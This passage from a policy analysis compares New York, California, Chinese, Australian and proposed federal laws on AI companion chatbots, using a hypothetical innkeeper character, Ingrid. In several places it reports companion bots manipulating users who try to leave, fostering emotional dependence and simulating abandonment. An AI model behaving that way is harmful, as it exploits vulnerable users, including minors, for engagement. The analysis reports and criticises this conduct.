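New York's law also covers users whose age a company doesn't know, a gap left by the word "knows" in California's law. A company may offer the barred features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, and the user's own statement isn't enough. Anyone it hasn't checked gets the restricted version. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies must offer several ways to check, at least one of which doesn't require government ID, and had little time to prepare.

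Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called it the strongest such law in the country. Critics focus on its breadth. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are vague or undefined, so it is hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes a business group's warning that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools.

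The vagueness could also affect safety features. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from asking a teenager "Is this about the story or about you?" because the question is about her feelings, though it is probably lawful as a direct response to what she wrote. The memory rule is more worrying because it appears to stop the system from using what she confessed on Monday to interpret her message on Tuesday. The attorney general could clarify both points by writing rules under the law.

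### China

China's rules are the broadest of the four. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, shows that companies may not cater to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage real relationships. Companies also may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.

Several articles closely match the measures above. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there, which would rule out most of the manipulative goodbyes in the audit. Users can copy and delete their chat histories. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

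China's rules do not allow minors to have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other humanlike services. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the relevant article in the translated rules applies it to all continuous use.

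Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that when the deadline came, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-made personas with about ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

ByteDance then pointed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app. Maoxiang's mode for minors has only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But the app's privacy policy provides only that it "may" check ages, and a child can register with an adult's phone or ID number. The rule removed companions from the big general assistants and sent some of their users to a specialist app with weak age checks.

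### Australia, Congress and other states

Australia regulates chatbots mainly through industry codes under its Online Safety Act. Since March 2026, the codes have required companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children, with civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. They focus on harmful material, so a character that is only clingy raises fewer legal problems in Australia than in China or New York.

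The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. It would also make it a crime for companies to offer chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. Tech Oversight (2026), which supports the bill, notes that states could still pass their own protections.

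ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill would override parents, restrict speech and keep minors from companions that could tutor or coach them. At the end of June the bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote, and in late October Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

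Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027. Just Security reports that they focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and that for minors they also cover manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. Ingrid's complaint about the lonely inn could well count as simulated abandonment.

There has been little visible enforcement of the new companion laws. The Federal Trade Commission's study of seven companies had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action after nearly a year. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they relied on general consumer protection law.

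### Would SB 243 cover a story, a role-play or a game?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not on the company's purpose.

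The law excludes a bot that is a feature of a video game, but only if its replies are limited to the game. The bot must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game.

Ingrid could appear in three products. In a **free role-play**, users type whatever they like, and Ingrid remembers them from night to night. SB 243 almost certainly covers this. Labeling it an "RPG adventure" in the app store wouldn't change that, because Ingrid can discuss topics outside the game, such as a bad day at school.

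In a structured story, the user writes a premise and then picks from menus. The app accepts some natural language input, but Ingrid can't answer a confession and doesn't remember the user's life, so it is hard to see how she could sustain a relationship with anyone. SB 243 probably doesn't apply, because the product falls outside the law's definition of a companion chatbot and doesn't need the game exclusion.

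The **text game** may or may not qualify for the video game exclusion. If the player types "I can't face school tomorrow" and the game replies that there is no school on the mountain, the exclusion probably applies. If Ingrid instead asks what happened, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the game is a companion chatbot if she can also sustain a relationship. It is also unclear whether phone games qualify, because SB 243 defines a video game as one played on an "electronic amusement device", and a phone may not be one.

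The other laws would treat the same products differently. These are readings of the texts, and a court could disagree.

| Product | SB 243 | New York, Article 47 | New York, S. 9051-B | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free role-play | Yes | Only if it meets all three tests | Yes | Yes, if the emotional interaction continues |
| Structured story | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly, through the typed premise | Probably not |
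| Text game that stays on topic | No | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Text game that answers anything | Probably | Only if it meets all three tests | Yes | Depends on the emotional interaction |

Under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a system meets Article 47's definition only if it remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition is slightly broader because it doesn't mention memory or unsolicited prompts.

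S. 9051-B is far broader than either. It applies to nearly any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, and it has no exclusion for games. It also bars outputs suggesting that the AI is a fictional character who is human or has human emotions. Read literally, this means an AI can't speak as Ingrid to a 15-year-old in New York. It might still be allowed to narrate "Ingrid smiled and ladled out the soup," because it wouldn't be claiming to be her.

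### When does an exclusion reward a safer design?

Rijo (2026) concludes in *Explaining companion chatbot* that a product's function determines whether these laws cover it, however it is marketed. This is true of SB 243. A game company can avoid that law only by redesigning its characters so that they cannot hold the conversations that cause the most concern.

A game that qualifies for this exclusion has no duty under SB 243 to offer crisis help, so a player who types that she wants to die may get a reply about the weather in the game. Lawmakers could fix this by keeping the crisis duty for every product that accepts free text and dropping the other duties for narrow games.

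A product's label matters more under Article 47, which excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A general assistant could qualify for this exclusion even if thousands of users treat it as a romantic partner. S. 9051-B is stricter, exempting tools for these purposes only if they can't respond on other topics.

The three-part test gives companies another way to avoid Article 47's requirements. A company could stop its characters from asking unprompted questions about feelings, so that its product no longer met all three parts of the test. It would then no longer have to provide reminders or crisis referrals under Article 47. Removing the questions might reduce attachment a little, but that would not justify removing the crisis protocol too.

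A product that moves outside chatbot law can also fall under a different law. Newsom signed another bill on the same day as SB 1119. It requires social media companies to either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or exclude those users. A creation platform with a feed of short clips might avoid the rules on companions but, if it counts as social media, have to redesign its feed.

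### Compared with changing the product

Design measures such as a neutral goodbye or a crisis referral can cover every user without age checks, including isolated adults and teenagers who pass as adults. Character.AI's switch to stories covered only the minors it could identify. S. 9051-B would also reach fewer people because it protects only minors, though adults who don't verify their age would get the restricted version too.

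They also take less away from users. A user is unlikely to grieve because Ingrid now says goodnight politely. This advantage shrinks as the measures get stricter, and a character who can't remember yesterday or express a feeling may seem like a stranger to an attached user. After what happened at Replika, a company should introduce such limits gradually.

The main weakness of design measures seems to be compliance. Anyone can open an app and see whether it still offers minors a chat box, but testing whether its characters manipulate people who try to leave took 200 conversations per app, and checking what a reward model predicts requires access to the company's systems. The company also has a reason to do the minimum, since less clingy characters may reduce engagement. Reminders are the exception because they are easy to check and probably cost almost nothing, which may help explain why lawmakers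 like them.

The penalties vary widely. For a company with Character.AI's August 2026 revenue of $5.3 million, New York's daily penalty under Article 47, charged every day for a month, would equal about 8% of that month's revenue. Under S. 9051-B, the penalties for 212 violations would equal all of it. China's largest fine would equal only about four hours of revenue, so companies there have more reason to worry about suspension and about the safety assessment they must file before launch and when they reach 100,000 monthly users.

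Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects China's rules to move companies away from maximising engagement. Doubao and Qwen instead dropped their personas altogether. A large assistant can do that because personas are a side feature, but a company like Replika, whose whole business is the companion, has much more reason to argue over what counts as dependence.
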